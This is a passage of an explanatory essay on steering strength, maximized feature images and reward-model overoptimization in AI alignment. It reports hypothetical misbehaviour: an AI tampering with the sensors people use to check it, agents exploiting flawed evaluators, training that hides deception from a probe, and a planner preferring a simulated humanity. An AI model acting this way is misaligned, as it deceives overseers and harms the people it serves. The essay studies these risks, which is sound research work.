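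In a small dose-response test, *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) used a probe's direction to steer a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 60 prompts whose writers wanted acknowledgement, not feedback. Without steering, the model responded as the writers wanted 65% of the time. This rose to 82% when the added vector was half as long as the layer's average activation, and to 98% when it was equally long. At one and a half times that length, the text became incoherent.

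Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why this might happen. In their simplified model, each token's logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so steering adds α times a fixed number M(z) to the logit of token z. M(z) is high for tokens that are much more likely after text with the concept than after text without it. If p(z) is the token's usual probability, the steered probability is

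p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the tilted distribution from image sampling, applied to the next token.

Suppose we steer towards joy, and only three tokens are possible: "table", with M = 0, "glad", with M = 1, and "ecstatic", with M = 3. If their usual probabilities are 89.9%, 10% and 0.1%, steering gives:

| α | "table" | "glad" | "ecstatic" |
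|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| 3 | 8% | 18% | 74% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The total for joyful words rises at every step, but "glad" rises and then falls. By α = 5, the model would write "ecstatic" almost every time. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and then fall as "glad" does, and that only those with the highest M keep gaining. This model never loses the concept, but it does lose the variety of words needed to write about it.

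They also prove that for small α, the model's average error at predicting ordinary text grows with α². Doubling a small push therefore roughly quadruples the added error but only about doubles the gain in concept words. This helps explain why moderate steering can change behaviour while adding little error.

Real models also rescale the residual stream before producing an output, so when α is very large, the added direction outweighs everything else in the stream and the prompt no longer affects the result.

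Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 language models and 12 concepts, and used another model to judge whether each concept was present in the output. As strength increased, the concept's presence mostly rose along an S-shaped curve and then levelled off. In some cases, though, the most likely token at high strength was a dash or full stop, and the text degenerated without expressing the concept. At a strength of α = 200, the most likely words for joy included "happiness" and "ecstatic", and those for lying included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". None of the words for lying is a lie, so a model can produce vocabulary associated with a concept without showing the behaviour.

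### How wide is the useful range?

Anthropic's *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024) tested 29 features at steering factors from −20 to 20. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed fairly steady between −5 and 5 and fell more steeply outside that range. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* reports a similar range for medical questions.

Ronge and colleagues object that these tests only measure damage. A feature that barely affects the output would also leave the scores intact, so the range doesn't show which steering strengths make the output express the concept. In their experiments, a coefficient of 2 was enough to make Llama name coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink, while they used 10 for sadness and 15 for hypothetical statements. They found that the useful strength depended on the feature and the layer.

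The effect also depends on the direction of the push. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered two models towards and away from six character traits. Text became incoherent at lower strengths, and more abruptly, when the steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering worked at least as well as prompting for personality traits, but much worse for imitating public figures, which takes knowledge as well as a manner. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, so even successful steering can make text less coherent.

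Some of this damage comes from pushing every input by the same amount. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the strength according to where an input's activations lie relative to the usual distribution, and reports good control without the text collapsing. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared uniform steering with two more controlled methods on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. As the strength rose, uniform steering moved the activations much further from their target, and the text became less coherent. Keeping activations near their normal range works much like using a prior when searching for an image that maximizes a feature.

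### Do the three methods trace one curve?

A simple hypothesis is that every feature's concept becomes clearer up to some activation and then fades. The first part has reasonable support. In natural text, the concept is often vague at weak activations and usually clearer at strong ones, and Cardoso and colleagues' ratings suggest that it keeps getting clearer somewhat beyond the natural maximum. The exceptions, such as the layer 3 neuron, are readouts that don't seem to have a single concept to begin with.

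There is much less evidence that the concept fades as activation increases further. Natural text can't show this, because it doesn't push the feature past its usual range. Prompt searches reach higher activations, but the garbled prompts for the "example" neuron still contained the concept at the highest activations found. Too much steering clearly makes the output worse, but the model's ability to write usually fails first. A page that repeats "ecstatic" is incoherent but still on the same subject. Whether it has lost the concept depends on whether the concept was the word or the state of mind.

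Activation levels also aren't directly comparable across the three methods. When a prompt drives a feature to three times its natural maximum, the activation results from every earlier layer processing real tokens. Adding the same amount by steering leaves the rest of the residual stream unchanged, which may produce a combination that never occurred in training. A model could work normally under one method and break down under the other.

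The evidence is weakest for the concepts that matter most to the safety argument. Many of the clearest results concern features for words, phrases or topics, where anyone can check whether the concept is present. It is much harder to judge whether a prompt that strongly activates an honesty feature is especially honest or just talks about honesty a lot. To test the curve properly, researchers would need to take one such feature, produce text at matched activations with all three methods, and have people judge the text without knowing the activations.

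## Is a maximized image the right comparison for an AI that pursues a concept?

The comparison grew out of an argument about human values. In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile, meaning that if a powerful system's goals leave out one thing people care about, the future it creates may be worth almost nothing. A system with no notion of boredom, for example, might repeat one perfect moment forever. In 2019, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubted that every gap between a description of value and the real thing, however small, would lose everything. Grace also pointed out that if AI doesn't take over abruptly, people can keep correcting it, so a lot depends on whether their corrections keep pace with AI's growing influence.

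### The perfect cat

In the discussion that followed, a commenter noted that adversarial examples had already shown that a network's concepts can differ wildly from ours, but that somebody had gone looking for those failures. An AI that optimizes the world for its own imperfect idea of the good is a case of extremal Goodhart, with no adversary involved, so perhaps it would never run into such failures. As a test, the commenter suggested looking at the image that a classifier scores highest as a cat. If it looks like a cat to us, then by analogy a network's perfect utopia might also be pretty good. The commenter then quoted the passage in *Feature Visualization* about noise and high-frequency patterns, and wondered whether it had already shown that the image would not look like a cat.

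Maximizing a feature of a standard classifier largely does leave its concept behind. Gradient ascent tends to end in static, even with no adversary involved. But Engstrom and colleagues later got recognizable features from a robust network with no prior in the search, so whether the concept survives depends on how the network was trained. Whether the analogy extends to an AI pursuing utopia is a separate question, because such an AI has to choose among things it can bring about, while a search over pixels can produce any picture.

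### Do learned concepts match human ones?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Grace that "a little bit wrong" means nothing until somebody says how to measure distance. Two descriptions of a good future may look almost identical to a person but be far apart in a network's representation, or the other way round. Wentworth later sketched a toy model. Near the best possible outcome, value falls off roughly as

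U ≈ U_max − ½(k₁d₁² + k₂d₂² + …)

where each d is the distance from the best outcome in one direction, and each k is how much that direction matters. If one k is 100 and another is 0.01, an error of 1 costs 50 in one direction and 0.005 in the other. Value is then fragile against some errors but not others, and a flawed goal does little harm if the available options differ only in directions that hardly matter. Wentworth said the model has a long list of problems. An obvious one is that it applies only near the best outcome, while most maximized images are nowhere near a good example.

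Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that machine learning seems very good at learning distances. Any simple formula for recognizing objects would be fragile, yet networks recognize them well. Shah blamed adversarial examples on the training data, which let networks learn predictive concepts that differ from the ones people care about. Shah expected a network to learn roughly the human concept of a tree if it had more varied images, as well as touch and sound, and could interact with things.

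Wentworth agreed about trees but not about values. People mostly agree on what a tree is, and trees are clusters of similar things that a network needs to represent in order to predict the world. Values depend partly on situations that never happen, so a network might predict the world well without representing values. Wentworth also wanted a way to check that the concepts match, just as an engineer designing the world's largest bridge runs simulations rather than relying only on the fact that earlier bridges stood up. Shah replied that this was a different question, since the aim was to predict what will happen, not to guarantee it.

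Researchers could test Shah's prediction about trees by training a network on that richer data, searching for its highest-scoring tree without a prior, and asking people what they see. The results from CLIP are mildly discouraging, because it learned from text as well as images and Salvatore and colleagues still found noise that it scored far above matching photographs. But CLIP's training didn't include touching or moving things, so the prediction is still open. There is no equally simple test for values. Researchers could compare a network's judgements with people's in unusual cases, but only where people can judge reliably, and Wentworth's worry is mostly about cases where they can't.

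Shah conceded that freezing a network's learned measure of value and then making the agent using it much more capable was "reasonably likely to go badly", but expected the measure to keep learning along with the agent. Shah also doubted that freezing always leads to disaster, since two people's values differ too, and making one of them more capable doesn't obviously doom the other.

A similar question came up in a 2022 discussion of generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator to draw pictures and a discriminator to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. One commenter predicted that if you stopped training the discriminator and kept training the generator, the faces it drew would become strange. The commenter had not tried it, but the experiment would take little compute. A stronger version would then restart the discriminator's training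 to see whether the faces recover.

Retraining doesn't always solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues found that it failed for their digit classifier, which learned only from mistakes the search had already found. To retrain a measure of human flourishing, someone would also have to judge the strange new cases correctly.

### Convincing faces

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, returned to the subject with a different example. You could call human faces fragile too, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. But image generators don't forget noses. Grace showed eight faces from the website thispersondoesnotexist.com, without picking the best ones, and all of them looked normal. (Grace had once seen a face made of neon green goo there, but guessed that developers could make such failures very rare.)

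Grace thought that a person who leaves out boredom when trying to write down human values makes the same kind of mistake as a child who leaves out the nose when drawing a face from memory. A system that learns from many examples makes small errors spread over everything, and Yudkowsky said little about those in his argument. Grace thought that if AI learned human values as well as it learns faces, it might carry them out better than a person would.

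Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Asked to explain, he accepted that AI can learn what a face is, but said that if you ask it for the most face-like thing possible, the answer doesn't look much like a human face.

Grace and Soares were talking about different kinds of failure. Grace's faces are good evidence that learning from examples doesn't tend to drop an essential component, and Soares doesn't dispute this in his reply. But we can't learn much about maximization from the faces, because they weren't made by maximizing a score.

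A longer published reply to Grace set out when small errors are harmless. Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s, and let U′(s) be the AI's measure of it. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If s′ is the outcome that the AI's measure ranks highest and s* is the truly best one, then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε

Therefore, if the AI's scores are off by at most 1 point everywhere on a scale from 0 to 100, the option it picks is at most 2 points worse than the best one, however hard it optimizes. Grace is right about errors that are this small everywhere.

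The guarantee disappears if the error is small only on average. Suppose there are a million possible outcomes, and the measure is exactly right about all but one, a worthless outcome that it scores at 101. The average error is about 0.0001. A system that picks at random from the top 1% of outcomes has one chance in 10,000 of picking the worthless one, while a system that picks the highest-scoring outcome is certain to pick it. Training mostly controls the average error on the kinds of cases it includes. The published reply gives the example of an AI that interferes with the sensors people use to check its work, so that everything looks fine when it isn't.

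The researcher Ege Erdil made a related point in a recorded conversation with Ronny Fernandez, who found Grace's essay more persuasive. Erdil thought we clearly wouldn't trust the face generator's understanding of faces enough to hand it to an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. One monstrous face in a quadrillion does almost no harm, and developers can correct the mistake, but a good average record isn't enough when one bad decision could be catastrophic. Fernandez added that people can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly just by looking, but often can't judge the results of a plan. For example, a camera feed may still show a diamond in a vault after somebody has stolen the diamond and tampered with the camera.

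Erdil's objection was to the argument more than to its conclusion. Erdil was actually less worried about AI than Grace, for other reasons.

To meet Soares's challenge directly, someone would have to search all possible images for the one that a face detector scores highest, then show it to people who don't know where it came from. Bladon and Bent came fairly close with their model of the brain's face area, though they used a mild prior. Their picture looks like a face but not quite a human one, so both sides could find some support in it.

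One commenter expected that an image optimized for the face-detecting circuits of a particular person's brain would also look "pretty eldritch". If so, strange maxima wouldn't distinguish AI from people, who still recognize and care about faces. Nobody can run this optimization on a person's brain yet.

### The most typical face and the highest-scoring one

Much of the later discussion was about what "the most face-like image" means. A critic of Soares said that a machine learning researcher would naturally take it to mean the most probable face. A generator such as StyleGAN, the GAN behind Grace's examples, turns a list of random numbers from a bell curve into a picture. The most probable list is all zeros, and the critic posted the picture that a version called StyleGAN2-ADA makes from it, which was a normal human face.

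Soares instead seemed to mean the image that a discriminator or classifier scores highest. The critic asked why that image should matter, since nobody uses a face generator to produce it.

A defender of Soares answered that it matters because of what people want AI to do. Someone who wants a really good essay wants one that scores highly for quality, not the most probable one, which under a language model might be a single word, or the same word repeated if you adjust for length. The measure of quality therefore has to stay accurate while something searches hard for high scores. The defender thought learning such a measure was much harder than learning what ordinary essays look like, because a model can produce typical examples without having to judge extreme ones.

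The StyleGAN face is therefore good evidence that the network learned what faces usually look like, but it doesn't test any score. A planner has to rank its options, and the number it ranks them by is a readout in the sense used here. So a maximized image is the closer comparison for a system that looks for the highest-ranked option, while a generated face is closer to what a system does when it produces typical behaviour.

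Grace doubts that people will build pure maximizers. Finding the best of all possible actions takes far too much computation, so no real system fully maximizes. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of simple rules, such as "if your hands are by your legs and you are in the kitchen, raise them to your waist". It could tidy a house reliably without searching for new and strange ways to do it. If maximizers tend to cause damage, customers also have a reason to prefer something milder.

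The published reply to Grace agrees that such systems are possible, but argues that the difficulty of the task matters more than the design. Driving a car requires nothing strange. But if no human has ever managed a task, a system that reliably succeeds at it must, almost by definition, have found a new method, and according to the reply, many new methods involve things like acquiring resources or manipulating people.

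This disagreement is partly about future products, but we can also test it in existing systems. Researchers could give an agent harder and harder versions of a task, record the score it assigns to each plan it considers, and check whether the plans it chooses become less like anything in its training. Grace's picture is more accurate if agents solve tasks that people can't while keeping to familiar kinds of plan. If the successful plans are nearly always unfamiliar and high-scoring, Soares's comparison is more accurate.

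### A score combined with a model of what is typical

Critics of Soares also replied that a system doesn't have to choose between sampling and scoring. Guided diffusion, the approach behind EnergyDPS, combines a score with a model of ordinary images. A planner could similarly combine a model of realistic futures with a measure of how good they are. One critic thought this was closer to how the brain plans, and argued that maximizing a score alone is an outdated method that never produced good images.

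The defender of Soares agreed that this keeps images realistic, but said it trades quality for typicality. Little quality is lost with faces, because they are common in the training data. Good futures may be nothing like the present, so a strong preference for typical futures could rule out most of the best ones. The defender also thought the preference would actually apply to plans, because no planner has a perfect model of the world. A system restricted to plans like those people have tried before can't do much that people haven't done. Another commenter similarly said that training a system to imitate human examples doesn't take it beyond human performance, and that the usual way to exceed it is reinforcement learning, which rewards high scores.

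The critic didn't think the restriction was permanent. A model of what is typical can learn from the results of its own plans, so that futures that were once unusual become typical, and people often plan unusual things. The critic also suggested improving the generator and the score together, so that neither gets too far ahead. But the critic said that in existing diffusion planners, giving the score more weight produces plans that score higher and are less realistic, which is the trade-off the defender had described.

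The defender predicted that if a diffusion model were trained on all kinds of images except faces and then guided with a face classifier, getting a good face out of it would be extremely fiddly or impossible. Anyone with enough computing power could check this. Zhou and colleagues ran something like the reverse when they used a model trained only on faces to generate images for features unrelated to faces, and it still beat MACO on image quality. This slightly favours the critic, though the activations stayed within the natural range, and many of those features may have needed only a colour or a texture, whereas a face needs its parts in the right places.

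For planning, a useful experiment would be to raise the weight on the score gradually and have people judge the plans. If some setting gives plans that are workable and better than any in the training data, the combination does more than trade one quality for the other. If plans become unworkable before they get better than the training examples, the defender's objection holds.

### Giving the concept value inside an AI

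An AI can learn a concept without acting on it. Several people in the 2022 discussion said the real problem had always been that an advanced AI would understand what people value but might not care. In 2023, Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, proposed a way to connect learning a concept with acting on it, calling it a plan for "mediocre alignment".

Byrnes imagines an AI that works roughly as Byrnes thinks the brain does. One part produces thoughts, including imagined plans, and another gives each thought a value. The AI keeps thoughts with high values and acts on them. As a simple approximation, a thought's value is a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it. If a person suddenly came to love the moon, a moon poster would become appealing because the thought of the poster includes the moon, and a plan to blow up the moon would become horrible.

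The procedure for an AI would go like this:

1. Train the AI until it has learned the concept "human flourishing" from human language and video.
2. Find the activations that represent the concept, for example by recording which ones appear when somebody in a video says the words.
3. Use interpretability methods to check that these activations represent human flourishing, and not just a person saying "human flourishing" on video.
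4. Edit the AI's value function so that this concept has a very high value, and set everything else to zero or let it fade.
5. Let the AI plan and act.

Suppose an AI pursues a concept by choosing the plans whose predicted results activate it most strongly. Its planning is then a search for high activation. Unlike a search over pixels, this search is limited to futures that the AI's model of the world predicts its actions would cause. The limit works somewhat like a prior, but it excludes futures the AI thinks are impossible rather than unusual ones. It also excludes less as the AI becomes more capable.

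Byrnes describes the danger in almost the same terms. The concept of human flourishing is a fuzzy bundle of associations, and no future will match it perfectly. A very powerful AI that searched for the best possible match might end up with something weird or even catastrophic. It might stop people and society from ever changing, because change would make the match worse. It might also replace humanity with an endless version of the video game *The Sims*. The game is probably a poor match for human flourishing, but it could still be a better match than anything the AI could achieve with real people. If the game activated the concept at 0.7 and the best available future with real people reached 0.6, the AI would choose the game.

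Byrnes doesn't think the AI would deceive itself into believing that people are flourishing. A person who loves the moon wouldn't want to be tricked into thinking a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon, because they would judge that plan by their present values. A commenter objected that people fool themselves in similar ways all the time. Someone who already can't tell the moon from a paper circle can judge by their present values and still approve of protecting the circle.

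A partial remedy would be to detect when the AI is considering a future that its concepts don't fit, so that it can reject the plan. Warning signs might include unusual disagreement between several measures of a plan, or a state of the world model that the AI normally considers very improbable. But a cautious AI might reject every plan. Byrnes expects that its developers would then make it less cautious until it did something useful, and the remaining caution might not be enough. Byrnes also warns against adding up several safety scores, because a plan could fail badly on most of them and still get a high total from an extremely high score on one.

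At the end of 2025, Byrnes wrote in *My AGI safety research* that the plan has severe problems that may or may not be solvable. The biggest is continuous learning, because the AI would keep changing its concepts and discovering new options after developers planted a desire. Byrnes also dislikes how alien such a motivation would be, since no agent so far has had one like it. He is similarly critical of the main alternative, copying human social instincts into the AI's reward function, and says he has no better idea.

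Byrnes is writing about a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, and thinks aligning it will have somewhat more in common with aligning the agents that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with aligning language models. Researchers could still try a small version by training an agent in a simple simulated world, raising the value of a concept whose presence they can check directly, and letting the agent search more and more plans. Comparing a frozen concept with one the agent keeps updating would show which problem appears first. If the concept remained present as the search grew and the world changed, the worry about best matches would be weaker, at least for simple concepts.

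### Must an agent search for its evaluator's highest score?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 to the idea that caring about something means maximizing a measure of it. Turner's example is a person who likes candy. Certain neurons lead the person to seek candy in some situations, such as when they are hungry and see some. If we searched for whatever activates those neurons most, we would probably find a bizarre input that has little to do with candy, yet the person would still like candy in the ordinary way. On this view, we can't learn anything from a strange maximized image about whether an agent values the concept, because the agent would not seek out that image.

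Turner and Garrett Baker contrasted two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares about working hard, while the other cares only about getting the highest possible rating from an imagined version of the mother. They behave alike at first, but as they get cleverer, the second child notices that the imagined mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans slightly higher if they involve being near the gym. With enough intelligence, this child might find a meaningless string of symbols that the imagined mother rates 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The child who cares about hard work has no reason to look for such a string, because it wouldn't involve any work.

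The problem gets worse as a search considers more options. Suppose all plans are equally good and each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-rated plan is overrated by 0.85 on average when there are three plans, 3.2 when there are 1,000, and 4.9 when there are a million. This overrating is called the optimizer's curse. It grows slowly when errors are normally distributed, so searching a million plans isn't disastrous. A rating of 10 million comes from a different kind of error, which is extremely rare and enormous, and a search over every possible plan is sure to include it.

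Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an AI as intelligent as the one it evaluates, and thought that we should avoid designs that need one. Turner made three claims about agents that simply have values:

- Their values don't have to be perfect. Two pupils, one a little keener on grades and the other on learning, will probably both do well.
- Their values guide the search for plans and aren't what the search is trying to raise.
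- An agent that can think about its own thinking will avoid plans likely to fool it. An agent that wants diamonds can predict that fooling itself would produce fewer diamonds.

One of several objections from people in AI safety was that Turner compared a flawed evaluator with flawless values. If both have errors, an agent with a flawed evaluator manipulates it, while an agent with slightly inhuman values competes with us for resources to pursue them, and it isn't obvious which is worse. Turner answered that slightly different values can still lead to good outcomes, but a slightly wrong evaluator fails when an agent searches for its maximum.

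Another critic thought the problem came from simple evaluators that never change and face a huge range of options. An evaluator that compares each plan with a billion known patterns would still work if it lost a few of them, much like the pupils' values. A further objection was that any AI capable of difficult things must select strongly among plans, however it works internally, so we still need a reason to expect that selection to favour good outcomes.

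A commenter called tailcalled suggested that the hard-working child could go wrong by reading about the brain, concluding that surgery would reduce distraction, and asking a friend to operate. Turner accepted that such an agent can make terrible mistakes, but said it would not be looking for them. He also accepted that one part of an agent could mislead another. For instance, a person's taste for luxury might lead them to see buying a golden laptop as a way to help the economy, so that the purchase appeals to their generosity.

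*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research organization FAR AI, describes similar conditions for networks that help train or check a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit such a helper if the helper's output is its training signal, or if the main system understands its own situation. It is less likely to do so if its goal has little to do with the helper's output, as when the helper is an interpretability tool used only to look for hidden goals. The likelihood also depends on the main system's abilities, including how much computation it can spend on finding an exploit.

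Another objection to Turner is that an AI that maximizes might outcompete another developer's AI that doesn't. Turner thinks the maximizer would be at a disadvantage, because a system that considers every plan has to waste effort defending its own evaluator against the worst inputs it can find, most of which a sensible planner never considers.

Researchers could test Turner's account by giving an agent a learned evaluator with a known flaw and a world model good enough to predict that exploiting the flaw produces no diamonds. If the agent passes over plans that exploit the flaw, even as its search gets larger, then it isn't just looking for high ratings. If it takes such a plan whenever it finds one, then its values work like an evaluator that it maximizes. Running it against a maximizer with the same computing budget would also test the competitive claim.

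Turner's argument is about how a finished agent makes decisions. Because training reinforces whatever happens to score well, it can still favour behaviour that exploits a flawed evaluator, even if the agent never looks for high ratings.

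## What happens when a readout is used as a training reward?

Developers train language models by scoring their outputs and adjusting the weights to make better-scoring outputs more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Lately it has sometimes come from a probe. Reward models and probes are both readouts, and whether training on them produces something like CaffeNet's bell pepper static depends on what the training can change and how strongly it optimizes the score.

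### Searching over inputs, behaviour or weights

Activation maximization searches over inputs to a fixed network. The search is strong because a gradient guides every pixel, and the evidence from images applies most directly to this kind of search. An AI that picked plans using a fixed readout of their predicted results would be searching in a similar way, but with less freedom than a search over pixels.

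Reward training usually searches over a model's behaviour, changing the model while the readout again stays fixed. Nothing calculates which change to the text would raise the score most, so training can reinforce a strange text only if the model happens to write it. That makes each step much weaker than a step of gradient ascent on pixels. But each round starts from the model produced by the last, so many rounds can change the model a lot. The image results suggest that a learned readout will give high scores to some nonsense, but they don't show whether this kind of training will find it.

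A developer could also search over the weights of the network that holds the readout, by following the gradient of a probe's score back into the layers it reads. This can fail in a further way, because training can change what the activations mean. Suppose a deception probe computes v·z + b, and the layer it reads learns to subtract the same multiple of v from z on every input. The probe's score then falls everywhere. If later layers learn to add the multiple back, the model deceives people as often as before, without producing any strange output. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from an interpretability company, warns that naive training through a probe fails in this way. It recommends running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which makes training a search over behaviour again. A probe's readings can drift even when it supplies no reward. *Honesty Is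 a Race* (2026) tested a probe that had been fitted, before reinforcement learning began, to detect whether a problem's answer could be derived. In ten training runs, the probe still nearly always ranked derivable problems above underivable ones, but the average score of the underivable ones had crossed the original cutoff to the "derivable" side.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the founding experiment on searches over behaviour. They needed the true quality of a huge number of answers, and human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. Then they optimized a language model against one of the proxies and scored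 the results with the gold model.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. To measure how far each method had moved the model, they used the KL divergence from the starting model (the average log ratio of new to old probabilities), in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For best-of-n it is simply

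KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

so choosing the best of 1,000 answers costs 5.9 nats, and the best of 60,000 about 10. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward R well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly further optimization eats into it. Both depend on the method and the proxy, and R is 0 for the starting model. Take α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the first curve:

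| d | KL (nats) | Answers to choose from | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3.16 | 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

The true reward peaks at 1.25 and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. By d = 5 the whole gain is gone. With these constants, best-of-n would need 200 billion sampled answers per question to lose the whole gain, which is infeasible, but it can still lose part of it. Gao and colleagues proposed the curve from runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

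The curve for reinforcement learning bends more slowly. With the same constants, it wouldn't peak until d was about 55. The real constants differ between methods, though, and reinforcement learning uses far more KL to reach the same proxy score. The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. KL is therefore a poor way to compare optimization pressure across methods.

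Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons withstood optimization better. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy any sooner. Penalizing KL during reinforcement learning worked like stopping early, because it did not improve the gold reward at any given KL. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not explain the fall, because it would only make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the language model will eventually write answers that are much too long. The same thing happens, more severely, when a search tiles an image with bits of pepper.

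They also calculated the possible benefit of retraining the proxy. If the model travels the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh proxy for each, the final true reward is βd log k higher than with a single proxy throughout. This fits Rohin Shah's expectation that a measure does better if it keeps learning along with the agent. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage, and they didn't test it.

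The gold model is also a learned readout. If it shares an error with the proxies, its score will keep rising while people's opinion of the answers falls, and the experiment won't detect the decline.

Later researchers found much the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the truth. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the original set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how far one should optimize with a given amount of data. In their theory, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain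 can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the ceiling. If p is 0.01, then 300,000 comparisons support a budget of about 8.7 nats and a gain of at most 4.2σ, and spending more KL can't raise that limit. With only 600 comparisons the limit is 2.3σ, so 500 times as much data doesn't even double it. In their experiments, which allowed up to 8,192 answers per prompt, the peak gold reward did grow about as slowly as the theory predicts.

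### Rare, enormous errors

A limit on KL works somewhat like a prior on images. In the two-coordinate example, where u was the concept and v was irrelevant, the readout u + 3v scored 3.16 at its strange maximizer, (0.32, 0.95). Suppose a model's outputs vary like the natural data in that example, and training shifts their average. Shifting a normally distributed coordinate costs half the squared distance divided by the variance, so reaching the maximizer costs

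0.32²/2 + 0.95²/0.02 ≈ 45 nats

Shifting the average to (2.90, 0.09) gives the same score with a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats. Training with a tight limit on KL divergence would therefore raise the score almost entirely through the concept.

The strange route requires a large KL divergence only because large values of v are initially improbable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider the case where very large errors are less rare. They write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that if a model's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, another model exists with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first.

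The trick is to leave the model almost unchanged, but have it produce an output that scores above t in a fraction 10/t of cases. That adds about 10 or more to the average score, whatever t is. If the starting model exceeds t with probability P(t), the cost is roughly

(10/t) log[(10/t) / P(t)]

Compare a heavy tail, P(t) = 1/t³, with a light one, P(t) = e^(−t):

| Threshold t | How often the model exceeds it | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
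|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.16 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |

If the enormous scores are errors, true quality hardly changes, because 99,999 out of 100,000 answers are unchanged. A KL penalty therefore does not necessarily prevent high proxy reward with no real gain. In Turner and Baker's story, the meaningless string that the imagined mother rates at 10 million is such an error.

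The theorem shows only that such models exist, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that loosening the penalty can raise the true value indefinitely if that value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on text from a chat model, and the smaller model's scores looked roughly normal on random tokens. The larger model's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. Overall, this suggests light tails. But Gao and colleagues had seen true reward fall, which light-tailed, independent errors can't explain. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent, and that whatever earns an answer undeserved reward may also make it worse.

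### Probes and features as rewards

A probe is much simpler than a reward model, which is a whole network trained to judge outputs, and it relies on what a model already represents. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) found that a language model's activations contain linearly decodable information about whether its reasoning is correct, and used that information to choose among several attempts at a problem.

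*Features as Rewards* used such readings as a training reward. The researchers had Gemma-3-12B, an open model, write long factual answers. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the claims by searching the web, and the researchers used its verdicts to train probes on Gemma's activations. When the probes flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Further probes, running on a frozen copy of Gemma, scored how well it had retracted or corrected the claim. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and staying on topic.

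After 360 training steps, Gemma made 58% fewer false claims when it used the whole system, in which probes chose among 32 attempts at each correction. The trained model alone accounted for 10 of those 58 percentage points. Another 35 came from putting corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, because Gemma then made fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The corrections themselves accounted for the remaining 13.

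The intended quality rose, though the part of the gain that came from the new weights alone was modest. Gemma made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it hadn't just learned to say less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, and most benchmark scores barely changed. However, Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so its errors could have affected both steps. The researchers checked labels by hand. They also saw a few answers degenerate after repeated or severe corrections.

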